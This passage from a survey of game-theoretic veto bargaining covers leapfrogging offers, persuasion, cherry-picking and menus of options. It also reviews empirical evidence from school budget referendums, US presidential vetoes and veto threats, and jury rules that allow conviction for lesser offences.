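| Repeated offers that fall | 0.333 | 0.542 |
| Repeated offers, best equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.515 |
| Best menu, with commitment | 0.333 | 0.515 |

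In the last column, the right to come back helps the proposer if he leapfrogs and slightly harms him if he does not.

Refinements don't settle the choice between the two kinds of equilibrium. Ali and colleagues require that, after an unexpected refusal, the proposer still considers only types that were possible at the start. This excludes equilibria that rest on far-fetched beliefs, but both kinds meet the requirement. In the sale of a good, assuming that even the lowest-value buyer values the good at more than its cost leaves the seller with a single equilibrium payoff. The matching assumption for vetoes, that every type is above 0, does not rule out leapfrogging.

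A stricter critic could object that no type has a positive reason to accept an offer of 0, since she gets the same by refusing everything. Ali and colleagues reply that this offer is an artefact of letting outcomes vary continuously. If outcomes come in discrete steps, a small positive offer can serve the same purpose in some cases.

They conclude that norms, meaning shared expectations about how such bargaining goes, determine which equilibrium is played, and they suggest studying this in laboratory experiments. They also warn against assuming that a proposer always concedes more with each new offer. Cameron and McCarty's survey had predicted that Congress makes concessions when it passes a vetoed bill again, but a leapfrogging Congress would start with a very mild bill and, if that was vetoed, pass a much bolder one.

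Ali and colleagues also assume that accepted offers are never renegotiated, which is more worrying for politics, where an agreement is rarely final. In the two-type example, suppose the veto player accepts 0.2 and the proposer may then bargain again from there. He believes that her ideal point is 0.4, so he offers 0.6, which she likes as much as 0.2. But then the type whose ideal point is 0.6 would also accept 0.2, because it would soon bring her exactly what she wants, and leapfrogging would no longer separate the types. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and leave renegotiation to future work.

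### Committees and richer choices

Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, asks what a proposer can achieve with falling offers alone. He starts with a single voter who has one of two ideal points and a proposer who wants as much as possible. If the ideal points are 0.3 and 0.4, Coase's logic holds, and patient players end up at 0.6 whichever type the voter is. If they are 0.1 and 0.4, it fails. The proposer can first offer about 0.6 and then 0.2, and the higher type accepts 0.6 because 0.2 is just as far from her ideal point.

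In this second case, the proposer does better by coming back than by making a single offer if the higher type's probability is below 1/2, and worse if it is above 1/2. A single offer would get 0.8 from the higher type but nothing from the lower type. Ali and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of this work, regard such cases as less interesting than their own because the proposer can separate the types without leapfrogging.

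Evdokimov's main results concern committees whose members each receive a private signal about whether their ideal points are high or low. Suppose a proposal needs at least two votes, the signals are equally accurate, and the proposer sees how everyone voted. As the signals become perfect and the players patient, the proposer can get as much as if he knew the ideal points. The decisive voters would like to refuse together to convince him that their ideal points are low. But each expects the other to accept, and if only one refuses, the two votes cancel out as evidence and he makes the same proposal again. Neither therefore gains by refusing alone.

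The proposer gains no such advantage if he sees only whether his offer passed and the voters know each other's ideal points. Ali and colleagues show that the committee can then behave exactly like a single veto player with the median ideal point.

A stricter voting rule can help the proposer. Suppose one voter is much better informed than the rest and has an ideal point of 0.4 if ideal points are high. If they are low, the decisive voter accepts at most 0.2. The proposer can then get 0.6 when they are high, as before. Now suppose the rule requires one more vote, and he therefore has to come down to 0.1 when they are low. The informed voter likes 0.1 less than 0.2, so she accepts up to 0.7 to avoid it. If the new decisive voter would also accept 0.7, the proposer gains on average if the probability of high ideal points is above 1/2. The stricter rule makes rejection worse for the informed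 voter, which partly makes up for the proposer's inability to commit.

Outside veto bargaining, commitment can matter just as little. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) finds that a patient data broker has a range of equilibrium payoffs, the highest of which is close to the commitment payoff. A broker who can sort its customers within a single period gets the full commitment payoff immediately, however impatient the players are.

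*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a proposer who knows what the voters want, in a setting where each proposal that passes becomes the new status quo. When policy has many dimensions, or the voters are dividing a sum of money, he gets his favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial status quo. He can do this without commitment because he can build a different majority for each step. He can't do that when policy has one dimension and a single veto player must approve every change.

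## What if one side knows more about the proposal itself?

So far the veto player has known her ideal point v and could judge every offer, so a menu helped the proposer by letting her act on knowledge he lacked. But a legislator may not know how much deregulation she wants until she learns how much damage it would do, and a voter may be unable to tell what a complicated measure would change. A veto player who knows what she wants may also be able to prove it before the proposer draws up his menu. In each of these cases, a menu either serves a different purpose or doesn't help.

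### When the proposer controls what she learns

In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) assume that neither player knows v at first. The proposer makes an offer and designs a test of v, which can reveal anything from nothing to the exact value. He cannot hide or falsify the result. This is Bayesian persuasion, which appeared earlier only as a mathematical device for finding the best menu.

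A veto player with quadratic loss behaves as if she knew that her ideal point was E[v], her average estimate of v. Her expected loss is E[(v − a)²] if she accepts an offer a and E[v²] if she vetoes it, so she is willing to accept exactly when a is at most 2E[v].

In the uniform example, where v lies between 0 and 1, the veto player's estimate of v is 1/2 if nobody learns anything, and she accepts the proposer's ideal outcome, 1. He loses nothing, whereas his expected loss under the best menu is 1/3 when she knows v. Her expected loss is 1/3, the same as under the status quo. If she knew v, full delegation would reduce it to zero.

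The proposer has no reason to run a test in this example, or in any other where v cannot be negative. After a test, his best offer is twice her new estimate, up to 1. Her possible new estimates average to the old one, so a test cannot raise the average offer. It can only make the outcome less predictable, which never helps a risk-averse proposer.

If v may be negative, the proposer can gain from a test. The outcome stays at 0 however far the veto player's estimate of v falls below 0. He therefore loses at most the offer he would otherwise have passed if the news is bad, and the absence of bad news raises her estimate and lets him ask for more.

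Suppose v is uniform between −1 and 1, and the proposer also has quadratic loss. Her estimate is 0, so without a test nothing passes and he loses 1. Now let a test reveal only whether v is above some cutoff s between −1 and 0. If it is, her estimate rises to (1 + s)/2 and she accepts 1 + s, which costs him s². This happens with probability (1 − s)/2, so his expected loss is

(1 + s)/2 + (1 − s)s²/2.

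The best cutoff is s = −1/3. He then offers 2/3, and it passes two times out of three. The table compares this test with other possibilities.

| What the players learn about v | What passes | Proposer's expected loss | Veto player's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| She alone learns v; he makes one offer | 2/3, a third of the time | 0.704 | 0.185 |
| She alone learns v; he offers the menu [0, 1] | her ideal point, half the time | 0.667 | 0.167 |
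| Both learn v | 2v or 1, half the time | 0.583 | 0.208 |
| Both learn whether v is above −1/3 | 2/3, two thirds of the time | 0.407 | 0.333 |

The test leaves her no better off on average than the status quo. Half of the veto players who accept 2/3 have v between −1/3 and 1/3 and would have refused it if they had known v.

### Why two results are enough

Kim and colleagues prove that a more elaborate test can't do better. Suppose a test could lead to two different positive offers. If the proposer merged the two results into one, the veto player would accept the average of the two offers. A risk-averse proposer likes getting that average for certain at least as much as a gamble between the two, so he needs only one positive offer. To raise the estimate behind that offer with as few vetoes as possible, he does best to use a single cutoff that screens out the lowest values of v.

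In the example, a cutoff of 0 would give the highest average outcome, and a proposer with linear loss would choose it and offer 1. A proposer with quadratic loss makes a milder offer to reduce the chance of a veto.

Whether he should test at all depends on how far apart the two sides might be. Let E be her average estimate, and suppose it is between 0 and 1/2. Let L be the lowest possible value of v. Consider a test that sounds an alarm only if v is very close to L, which happens with a small probability ε. If there is no alarm, her estimate rises by about ε(E − L) and his offer by twice as much. If there is an alarm, he gets the status quo instead of 2E. The test is worth running if

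2u′(2E)(E − L) > u(2E) − u(0).

This holds when L is far enough below E. If v is uniform between L and 1 and his loss is quadratic, L must be below −1/3. It fails at L = −0.2, for example, because she accepts 0.8 without any test, and his loss of 0.04 is too small to justify risking a veto.

In a summary for the *American Journal of Political Science*, Kim and colleagues compare the test to an endorsement. A lobbyist who wants less regulation could ask a free-market think tank to endorse his bill. If the think tank would refuse only when the consequences would be catastrophic, it will rarely refuse, and its endorsement is enough to win over a friendly legislature. For a more sceptical legislature, he should approach a centrist think tank, whose endorsement is harder to get but more convincing.

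A more aligned veto player therefore faces an easier test. A likelihood-ratio shift towards higher values of v leads to a bolder offer and fewer vetoes. But when she already knows v and he offers an interval menu, such a shift can make vetoes more common, as in the earlier example with linear densities.

### Why a menu adds nothing, and when it does

With quadratic loss, the proposer does as well by fixing a single offer before the test as by seeing the result and adapting his offer to it. A menu cannot improve on the single offer, even if only the veto player sees the result, because he can do no better with a menu than if he saw the result too and adapted his offer.

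The proposer also does not need to promise not to make another proposal after a veto. The veto player rejects a proposal only when the test shows that v is on average below the status quo, and then no change would suit them both.

But he does have to commit to the test. Suppose he knew v from the start and could prove any true fact about it or stay silent. In the example, whenever v was above 1/3, he would prove it and get more than 2/3. She would then take his silence as a sign that v was low and would no longer accept 2/3. Kim and colleagues find that voluntary disclosure can get him the same result only if his positive offer is already 1.

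A menu becomes useful again if the veto player has linear loss, because her average estimate no longer determines what she accepts. Suppose the proposer's loss is linear too, and v is 0.1 with probability 0.8 and 0.7 with probability 0.2. Without a test, she accepts at most 0.267, although under quadratic loss she would have accepted 0.44. The proposer can now gain from a test even though v is never negative:

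- He can offer 0.7 and use a test that always gives a good result if v is 0.7, and does so 35% of the time if v is 0.1. A good result is just enough to make her accept. His expected loss falls from 0.733 to 0.664.
- If he can wait for the result, he offers 0.7 after a good one and 0.2 after a bad one, and loses only 0.56.
- If he has to fix his offers in advance, or cannot see the result, he can offer the menu {0.2, 0.7} and lower the rate of false good results to 25%. After a good result, both values of v are equally likely and she is willing to take 0.7. After a bad one she takes 0.2. His loss is 0.6.

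The menu recovers part of what he loses by being unable to adapt his offer, because it gives her something to accept after a bad result.

### The cherry-picking trap

In the persuasion model, both players know the same facts about the proposal when the bargaining starts. Often the proposer knows more. When the US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, critics suspected that Woodrow Wilson wanted its mutual-defence clause to shift power from Congress to the executive. Ali and colleagues use this case in *The Cherry-Picking Trap* to introduce a model in which the veto player asks why the proposer chose this proposal over others.

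Everyone knows the veto player's preferences, but only the proposer knows which policies are viable. He proposes one of them. With probability λ, the veto player is informed and sees what the policy would do for each of them. Otherwise, she knows only that he has proposed something. In veto bargaining with v = 0.3, for example, any viable policy between 0 and 0.6 would help both sides, but the proposer might prefer one at 0.9.

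Their main example uses simpler payoffs. A policy with characteristic x is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the veto player, and the status quo is worth 0 to both. Each viable policy's x is drawn from the exponential distribution with mean 1. A randomly chosen viable policy is therefore worth 1 on average to each side, and it benefits both with probability 0.86.

If the veto player is never informed, the proposer always proposes the policy with the highest x. With three viable policies, the highest x averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, so she gains on average and approves. With four, it averages about 2.08, so she would lose on average and rejects everything. If she is always informed, he proposes his favourite among the policies that benefit both, and extra options never make agreement less likely.

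Now suppose there are eight viable policies and the veto player is informed one time in four. When informed, she approves whatever benefits her. When uninformed, she cannot always approve, because the proposer would then propose a policy that harms her whenever it was worth at least a third more to him than the best policy that benefits both. This would happen so often that she would lose on average. She cannot always reject either, because he would then gain nothing by proposing harmful policies and would stop, so she ought to approve.

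In the only equilibrium, an uninformed veto player approves with probability 0.17. A policy that benefits both sides then passes with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.17, or about 0.38, and a harmful one with probability 0.13. The proposer therefore cherry-picks only if his favourite policy is worth at least about three times as much to him as the best mutually beneficial one. He proposes a policy that benefits both sides about 84% of the time, but only 34% of proposals pass.

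The veto player's distrust is rational even though the proposer is usually fair. Among the policies that benefit both, he chooses the one that benefits her least, so she gains little by approving a good proposal and may lose a lot by approving a bad one. With more policies to choose from, he can find one that gives her almost nothing, so she can tolerate even less cherry-picking. As the number of viable policies grows without limit, nearly every proposal benefits both sides, but the share that passes falls to 25% because only an informed veto player still approves.

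The proposer's freedom to choose hurts him too, as the expected payoffs with eight policies show.

| How the proposal is chosen | Proposer's payoff | Veto player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| He chooses freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| He commits to proposing only policies that benefit both | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| A random draw from the viable policies | 0.90 | 1.03 |

The proposer would also gain if the veto player were somewhat more likely to be informed. His threshold for cherry-picking would stay the same, but uninformed veto players would become more willing to approve, and more proposals would pass. Once uninformed veto players approve everything, further raising the chance that she is informed only hurts him.

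The same distrust can leave a proposer worse off for being good at finding policies. In one example from a version where he searches for them over time, doubling his speed lowers his payoff by 44% and the veto player's by 35%, because she expects him to hold out for a policy that suits him better.

### Broad and narrow menus

Ali and colleagues then require the proposer to offer several options. Many institutions have such rules. In several US states and other countries, a nominating body must give a list of candidates to whoever appoints judges. US federal hiring long followed a "rule of three", which gave the hiring manager three names to choose from.

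Suppose first that she is never informed and he must offer two options. She cannot tell them apart, so if she approves, she picks one at random. He offers his two favourites, whose average x is 1/2 lower than the highest x. She is now willing to approve when there are up to six viable policies, compared with three when he makes a single proposal.

The menu works here because the proposer has to include options he likes less. In the models of private taste, a menu helps because the veto player knows best which option suits her. Here, she may know less than the proposer about every option, and Ali and colleagues call this "*in*expertise-based delegation".

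A narrow menu can be worse than a single proposal if the veto player may be informed. With a single proposal, the proposer must choose between a policy that an informed veto player will approve and one that exploits an uninformed veto player. With two options, he can include both. As a result, when there are eight viable policies and λ = 1/4, an uninformed veto player rejects every two-option menu, and the share of cases that end in approval falls from about a third to about a quarter.

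The outcome depends on the share of the viable policies that the proposer has to offer. With very many policies, if he offers the fraction b with the highest x, their average x is 1 + ln(1/b). An uninformed veto player breaks even when this equals 2, which gives b = 1/e, or about 37%. She always approves if he has to offer more than that and never approves if he has to offer less. For other payoffs, there may be a range between "broad" and "narrow" that the theorem does not cover.

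In the example with λ = 1/4, Ali and colleagues compute payoffs for two to ten viable policies. The veto player prefers a menu of two to a single proposal in every case. Even when the menu is too narrow for her to approve it uninformed, she gains when informed because she can take the one good option on it. The proposer gains from the menu only with four to seven viable policies.

The party with the final say may also want several options when it can evaluate them all and commit to a rule. Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, study a division that proposes projects to headquarters and can hide those it likes less. Suppose project A is worth 10 to the division and 4 to headquarters, and project B is worth 4 to the division and 9 to headquarters. If the division can propose only one project and headquarters approves A half the time, the division proposes A and hides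 B, because A gives it 5 on average and B gives it at most 4. Headquarters then gets 2 on average.

If the division can propose both, headquarters can promise it the same 5 by choosing A with probability 1/6 and B otherwise. The division then has no reason to hide B, and headquarters gets about 8.2. In both cases, headquarters has to turn A down some of the time so that the division does not gain by hiding better projects. When both projects are proposed, it can turn A down and still choose B. Guo and Shmaya show that allowing more than two proposals cannot reduce headquarters' worst-case regret any further.

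### When the veto player can prove what she wants

In the last case, the veto player again knows v, but she can now disclose facts about it before the proposer sets the menu. Kartik and colleagues discuss this with their example of a salesperson who decides which products to show a customer. The price rises with the square of a product's quality, so each customer has an ideal quality v. The best product has quality 1. Before the salesperson chooses what to show, the customer can prove that v lies in any set that contains it. For example, a customer with v = 0.3 could prove that v is between 0.2 and 0.5, but not that it is below 0.2.

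Two equilibria always exist. In one, every customer stays silent, and in the other, every customer proves exactly what v is. Both are equilibria because the salesperson can respond to an unexpected disclosure by assuming the highest v consistent with it. If a customer proves that v is between 0.2 and 0.5, he assumes that it is 0.5 and shows her only the product of quality 1, which no customer with v below 0.5 prefers to buying nothing.

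No customer does better by proving her exact v than she would if everyone stayed silent. If v is 1/2 or less, a salesperson who knows v leaves her no better off than if she bought nothing. If v is above 1/2, he shows her the best product, which is on his best menu anyway.

If the seller would show every product to a customer who discloses nothing, no customer can do better than to stay silent, whatever her preferences and whatever she could prove about them. By staying silent, she gets her ideal quality, or the highest quality on offer if her ideal is higher still.

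*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) shows that a buyer who faces a seller with a single product cannot gain if her only choice is between revealing exactly how much she values the product and revealing nothing. But she may gain if she can prove that her value lies in some range. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1, so the seller charges 1/2 when buyers reveal nothing. If each buyer instead proves whether her value lies between 1/2 and 1, between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on, the seller's best price in each group is the lowest value in it. Buyers with values above 1/2 pay the same as before, and the others now buy too.

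A veto player can similarly gain from partial disclosure if the best menu for silent types leaves options out. Kartik and colleagues describe a case in which the proposer's loss is linear and the density of v falls over a short range near 0, then rises. For instance, the density could fall linearly from 0.9 at v = 0 to 0.5 at v = 0.2, then rise linearly to 1.65 at v = 1. If everyone is silent, the salesperson shows only the best product, and the 35% of customers with v below 1/2 buy nothing.

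Suppose that customers with v below 0.2 can prove that it is, and the others can prove that theirs is higher. The density falls within the first group, so the salesperson shows those customers every quality up to 0.2 and they get exactly what they want. The density rises within the second group, so he still shows them only the best product. The 14% of customers in the first group gain, the others lose nothing, and the salesperson's expected loss falls from 0.355 to 0.342.

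With proof of who is reluctant, he can make the small offers to those customers alone. If he had added the lower qualities to everyone's menu, customers with v between 0.5 and 0.6 would have switched from 1 to 0.2, and his loss would have risen.

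## How well does the theory fit real vetoes, referendums and menus?

Researchers have often tested the theory's predictions about single offers but have hardly tested its predictions about menus. Nobody can observe ideal points, so researchers have to infer them from votes, speeches or the bargains themselves, and their results depend partly on how they infer them.

### School budgets

A school board that knew what its voters wanted and tried to spend as much as possible would propose the largest budget that a bare majority would accept. The yes vote would then be just over 50% in rich and poor districts alike. A board that proposed the median voter's favourite budget would win by a larger margin.

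Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied 544 New York school districts outside the cities in 1975–76. They estimated how much a typical district would spend, given local incomes and the cost to taxpayers, and linked each district's departure from that estimate to its vote. Large districts behaved more like a board that maximises spending, while small ones proposed spending closer to what the median voter wanted. Romer and colleagues acknowledge that size is an imperfect measure of how much a board wants to spend, since voters in large districts may also want more spending or disagree more among themselves. Their simulations suggest that changing the voting rule would change spending considerably.

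Of the 544 districts, 142 lost their first vote, so the boards did not know exactly what voters would accept.

The best evidence that a worse status quo raises spending comes from Oregon. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* examines districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986. Large districts got more spending than voters wanted because a no vote would have left schools with an inadequate budget and perhaps closed them. A new rule, in force from 1987 to 1990, guaranteed each district at least its previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran and colleagues found that this sharply limited school boards' power to win approval for large budgets. Their result is more persuasive than the earlier one because the state changed the status quo, which let them compare spending before and after.

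### Presidents and Congress

A president should benefit more from the veto when she wants less spending than Congress than when she wants more. She can credibly threaten to veto an increase she doesn't want, but if she wants a larger budget, vetoing a modest one only leaves her with an even smaller one. In 1988, Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins found this pattern in spending bills, according to Cameron and McCarty.

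McCarty and Poole (1995), in *Veto Power and Legislation*, tested the single-offer model on 5,090 proposals that won votes in Congress between 1961 and 1986. They used members' votes to estimate where legislators, proposals and status quos fell on a left–right line. They placed each president on the same line by treating the positions he took on bills as votes.

In the model, the proposer should offer his ideal outcome if the president would accept it (v above 1/2). Otherwise, he should offer a compromise exactly as far from the president's ideal point as the status quo is.

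When McCarty and Poole sorted the proposals by this rule, 778 fell into the compromise group. In that group, a proposal's distance from the president depended mainly on the status quo's distance from the president, and not clearly on the proposer's position. In the other group, the proposer's position mattered most. The model predicts this pattern, but not the size of the effects. It predicts that a proposal's squared distance from the president changes one for one with the status quo's squared distance in the compromise group, and with the proposer's in the other group. For each unit of change in those distances, the proposal's squared distance changed by 1.44 in the compromise group and 3.66 in the other.

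The pattern weakened when McCarty and Poole used the data to sort the proposals into groups. Only 156 then counted as compromises, and the proposer's position mattered in both groups. Of the models they compared, only one in which Congress is unsure what the president wants allows for an effect in both. A proposer who knows v compromises exactly as much as he has to, whatever his own ideal point, but one who does not know v weighs a better outcome against the risk of a veto, so his own preferences affect the offer. McCarty and Poole point out that this model also makes less specific predictions than the others, so it is harder to refute.

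Congress conceded less than the single-offer model predicts. Even the compromises were on average further from the president than the status quo, so the model implies she would veto them. One reason may be that the sample includes amendments, since a president can dislike an amendment and still sign the bill.

### Do veto threats work?

In Matthews's cheap-talk model, Congress responds to a veto threat with a concession, and the president then signs or vetoes the compromise. In Ingberman and Yao's model of public pledges, the president never signs a bill she has pledged to veto. Cameron and colleagues compared the two models using 443 bills that Congress sent to presidents between 1945 and 1992. They included all 162 vetoed bills above a minimum level of importance and a random sample of 281 signed bills. At least two people read the history of each bill and recorded any threats and concessions.

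| What happened before the president decided | Veto overridden | Veto stood | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 14 | 79 | 244 |
| Threat, no concession | 6 | 27 | 0 |
| Threat, some concession | 7 | 29 | 27 |
| Threat, full concession | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Presidents signed 27 bills after Congress made only some concession, which contradicts the commitment model. After correcting for the extra vetoes in the sample, Cameron and colleagues estimate that such cases make up 53% of all threatened bills. Another 29 vetoes stood after Congress had made some concession. These also contradict the model, in which a president who has made a pledge vetoes a bill only if she knows that Congress will override her.

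Matthews's model does better, but it cannot explain the 33 threats that brought no concession. Congress overrode six of the resulting vetoes and came within ten votes of overriding another 12. Cameron and colleagues suggest that Congress may have shaped these bills with an override in mind and made concessions too small to appear in the records.

In Matthews's model, the 93 vetoes without a threat are possible only in the equilibrium where talk conveys nothing. An outsider cannot tell which equilibrium the players are in, so the study does not count these vetoes against the model. Of the 93, 74 concerned bills in the least important category, which presidents may not have bothered threatening to veto.

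These counts do not show that the threats caused the concessions, since Congress might have changed the bills anyway. Hassell and Kernell's *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders* (2016) compares riders that drew a veto threat with riders that did not, from 1985 to 2008. Riders are unrelated provisions that Congress attaches to bills the president can hardly refuse, such as annual spending bills. Their *Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills* (2016) gives the main figures. Presidents threatened 261 of 989 riders, and a threat raised the probability that Congress would remove a rider before final passage from 18% to 58%, with other characteristics held constant.

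The comparison may still mislead because presidents choose which riders to threaten. It overstates the effect of a threat if they pick riders that are already in trouble, and understates the effect if they pick those that Congress most wants to keep.

The threats in this study are formal ones, taken from the statements that the White House sends to Congress about pending bills. According to Kernell's *Veto Rhetoric*, each threat proposes changes that would allow the president to sign. In Matthews's model this detail would make no difference, because the president can only convey whether she will go along with Congress. But real bills contain many provisions, and she can at least tell Congress which ones she objects to.

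Veto threats had little or no effect in the House, but in the Senate they made opponents more likely to delay the bill and members more likely to remove the rider. A model that treats Congress as one proposer cannot explain this difference. Hassell and Kernell argue that a threat helps the president's party colleagues coordinate, and the Senate's rules give a minority more ways to obstruct a bill. A threat may therefore work partly by changing what Congress can pass, even if it does not change what Congress believes about v.

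Guenther and Kernell (2021), in *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, found a similar effect in ordinary legislation. Between 1985 and 2016, presidents threatened to veto 844 bills that authorised government programmes. Only 186 reached the president, who signed 133, and Congress enacted eight more by overriding vetoes. Threats kept about half of the disputed provisions out of these 186 bills, far more than Congress dropped from comparable bills without a threat.

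More than three quarters of the threatened bills never reached the president. Many of these might have failed anyway, since 58% of unthreatened bills that passed one chamber also got no further. But if threats stopped some of them, studies that cover only bills Congress passed, like that of Cameron and colleagues, miss part of the veto's effect.

### Vetoes for an audience

In the models so far, a veto happens because the proposer has misjudged what the veto player will accept. Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty suggested instead that Congress sometimes wants the veto because of what voters will conclude from it. In a simple version of their "blame-game" model, described by Cameron and McCarty, Congress knows the president's ideal point but voters do not. Her opponents in Congress gain if voters decide that her ideal point is further from their own than they had thought.

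Suppose voters think the president's ideal point is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, and they themselves want more change than either. The president cares only about policy. Congress has linear loss, and it values lowering the voters' estimate of the president's ideal point by 0.1 as much as moving policy by 0.2.

If her ideal point is 0.1, Congress has two main choices:

- It can pass 0.2, which either type of president would sign. Voters then learn nothing, and their estimate stays at 0.25.
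- It can pass 0.8, which only a president at 0.4 would sign. The veto costs Congress 0.2 in policy but lowers the voters' estimate to 0.1, which is worth 0.3 to Congress. Congress therefore provokes the veto.

If her ideal point is 0.4, Congress also passes 0.8 and she signs it. Compared with passing 0.2, Congress loses 0.3 because she looks more moderate, but gains 0.6 in policy.

Congress would have no use for a menu when it wants the president to veto a bill, because it already knows what she would accept and does not want her to accept it.

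Such vetoes occur only when voters are unsure what the president wants and Congress cares more about its public image, relative to policy, than she does. The model predicts that they will be more common in election years and when the public thinks the president is moderate, and that her approval will fall afterwards. Groseclose and McCarty found such falls. Five of the vetoes in the study by Cameron and colleagues also fit the model well. They came in presidential election years, after Congress had made no concessions, and the attempts to override them failed by wide margins.

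John Gilmour tried to compare the two explanations. He reasoned that a veto should come as a surprise if Congress had misjudged the president, and in 2001 he found that newspapers had predicted most vetoes. This favours the blame-game model, but a proposer who is unsure of v may knowingly make an offer that will probably be vetoed. In the earlier example with v spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best single offer passes only a third of the time, so a journalist who always predicted a veto would usually be right.

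Laboratory experiments could separate the explanations, because the experimenter controls what each player wants and knows. In 2004, Cameron and McCarty knew of little or no experimental work by political scientists on veto games. The closest substitute was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers typically offer more than the theory predicts, and the other player sometimes refuses a small share.

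In the ultimatum game, unlike in veto bargaining, the players never want the same outcome. But if veto players also turn down deals that barely benefit them, a type at 0.3 might refuse 0.55 as well as 0.6. This would be a serious problem for a proposer who makes a single offer, but much less of one if he offered [0, 1], because each type between 0 and 1 could then choose her ideal outcome.

### Menus in legislation

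Kartik and colleagues point out that a law can work as a menu. If Congress authorises spending up to a limit, a president who controls the agencies can choose any amount up to that limit. They quote former senator Russ Feingold, who said of the first coronavirus stimulus in 2020 that Congress had to decide how much discretion to give the executive.

Congress widened such a menu after a veto in 2007, when it was funding the Iraq war. In April, the Democratic-controlled Congress passed a bill that paid for the war but set a timetable for withdrawing troops. George W. Bush vetoed it on 1 May, and the House fell well short of the two thirds it needed to override him. Later that month he signed a funding bill that set goals for the Iraqi government but no withdrawal deadline, which left the pace of withdrawal largely to him.

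Charles Cameron's 2000 book on presidential vetoes presents strong evidence that Congress starts with a demanding offer and then concedes, according to Cameron and McCarty. This pattern fits the equilibrium with falling offers better than leapfrogging.

Other explanations also fit the Iraq case. The White House had announced the veto in advance, so Congress had little to learn from it, but Democrats could show voters that the president was refusing to end an unpopular war. Bush also argued from expertise, saying that military commanders should make such decisions.

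Even the status quo is unclear. Without a bill, the money for the war would eventually have run out, which was the outcome Bush least wanted. If Congress could have made only one offer, it would have been in a strong position. But Bush could expect another bill before the money ran out, because few members wanted to leave troops without funds.

### Who gains when juries can convict of a lesser offence?

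A rule that lets juries convict of lesser offences corresponds to the full menu in the earlier comparison. The rule never makes juries worse off, but its effect on the prosecutor and the defendant depends on how severe juries tend to be and on the prosecutor's attitude to risk.

The table compares the best single charge with the full menu for the two distributions from earlier examples, with the heaviest possible sentence set at 1. The full menu leads to no acquittals.

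| Juries and prosecutor | Best single charge | Acquittals under that charge | Average sentence, single charge → menu | Prosecutor's expected loss, single charge → menu | Defendants with a lighter sentence under the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform density, quadratic loss | 0.667 | 33% | 0.444 → 0.500 | 0.407 → 0.333 | 33% |
| Density 2v, quadratic loss | 0.781 | 15% | 0.662 → 0.667 | 0.193 → 0.167 | 46% |
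| Density 2v, linear loss | 1 | 25% | 0.750 → 0.667 | 0.250 → 0.333 | 75% |

The last two rows have the same juries and differ only in the prosecutor's attitude to risk. The rule helps the risk-averse prosecutor because it prevents acquittals, but it hurts the risk-neutral one because severe juries no longer have to choose between the maximum and nothing. With linear loss, the prosecutor's expected loss is 1 minus the average sentence, so the rule cannot help both the prosecutor and defendants as a group.

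Within each group, some defendants gain and others lose. In the first row, those who face a jury with an ideal sentence between 1/3 and 2/3 get a lighter sentence than under the single charge. Defendants with the most lenient or most severe juries do worse, because under the single charge the most lenient would have acquitted them and the most severe could have given them no more than 0.667.

The model therefore predicts fewer acquittals but makes no general prediction about the average sentence. Real juries also differ from the veto player in the model. They usually choose among a few offences, and a judge often sets the sentence. What jurors think is right depends on the evidence, which the prosecutor helps to select.

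### Search committees and salespeople

Search committees often put forward several candidates, and salespeople usually show customers several products, as the theory predicts. However, this is weak evidence, because other theories also predict it. A customer may want to compare products before she buys, and a committee may be unsure which candidate is best.

Some institutions require a list, like the "rule of three" in US federal hiring. Such rules may be useful even if committees always gain by offering a choice, as the theory of private preferences suggests, because a committee's best menu may still be narrower than the manager would like. She may also suspect that the committee has chosen the candidate who suits it best, as in the cherry-picking model.

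A better test would use records of the candidates or products that the proposer held back. With these, researchers could check, for example, whether salespeople offer a wider range of products when their commission levels off.

### Expertise, draft bills and many issues

To test the theory on legislation, a researcher needs to know why Congress gave the executive discretion. It may have wanted to use the executive's expertise or to avoid a veto, and these motives lead to opposite predictions about how discretion changes when the two sides become more aligned. If both matter, their effects could cancel out, and a study might wrongly conclude that neither motive matters.

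Party control is only a rough measure of alignment. Hassell and Kernell count no riders that drew a veto threat in 1993–94, when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers, but 66 between 2003 and 2006, when Republicans held nearly the same advantage. Studying bills with enough support to override a veto could isolate the veto motive. Congress does not need the president's consent for those bills, so any discretion it still gives her must have another cause.

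Discretion in the final law may also be a poor measure of the menu. Congress could offer the president several draft bills and pass the one she prefers, or it could pass a single bill that leaves the choice to her. These are the same menu in the model, but a study that counted discretionary clauses would miss the first. The two also differ in practice, because discretion within a law can pass to the next president, who may want something else.

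The theory also assumes that outcomes lie on a line. This describes voting in Congress fairly well. McCarty and Poole report that a single dimension accounts for over 81% of the votes cast between 1789 and 1985. The assumption fits a spending bill with unrelated riders less well, because Congress can give the president what she wants on one issue in return for a concession on another. Such trades work much like the payments that the theory rules out.

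State rules sometimes limit such trades. Many governors can veto individual items in a bill, and some states allow each bill to cover only one subject. Brown (2012) used simulations to show that these rules can make an executive far more powerful in bargaining because they reduce the number of dimensions. The one-dimensional theory may therefore fit governors under these rules better than it fits presidents.
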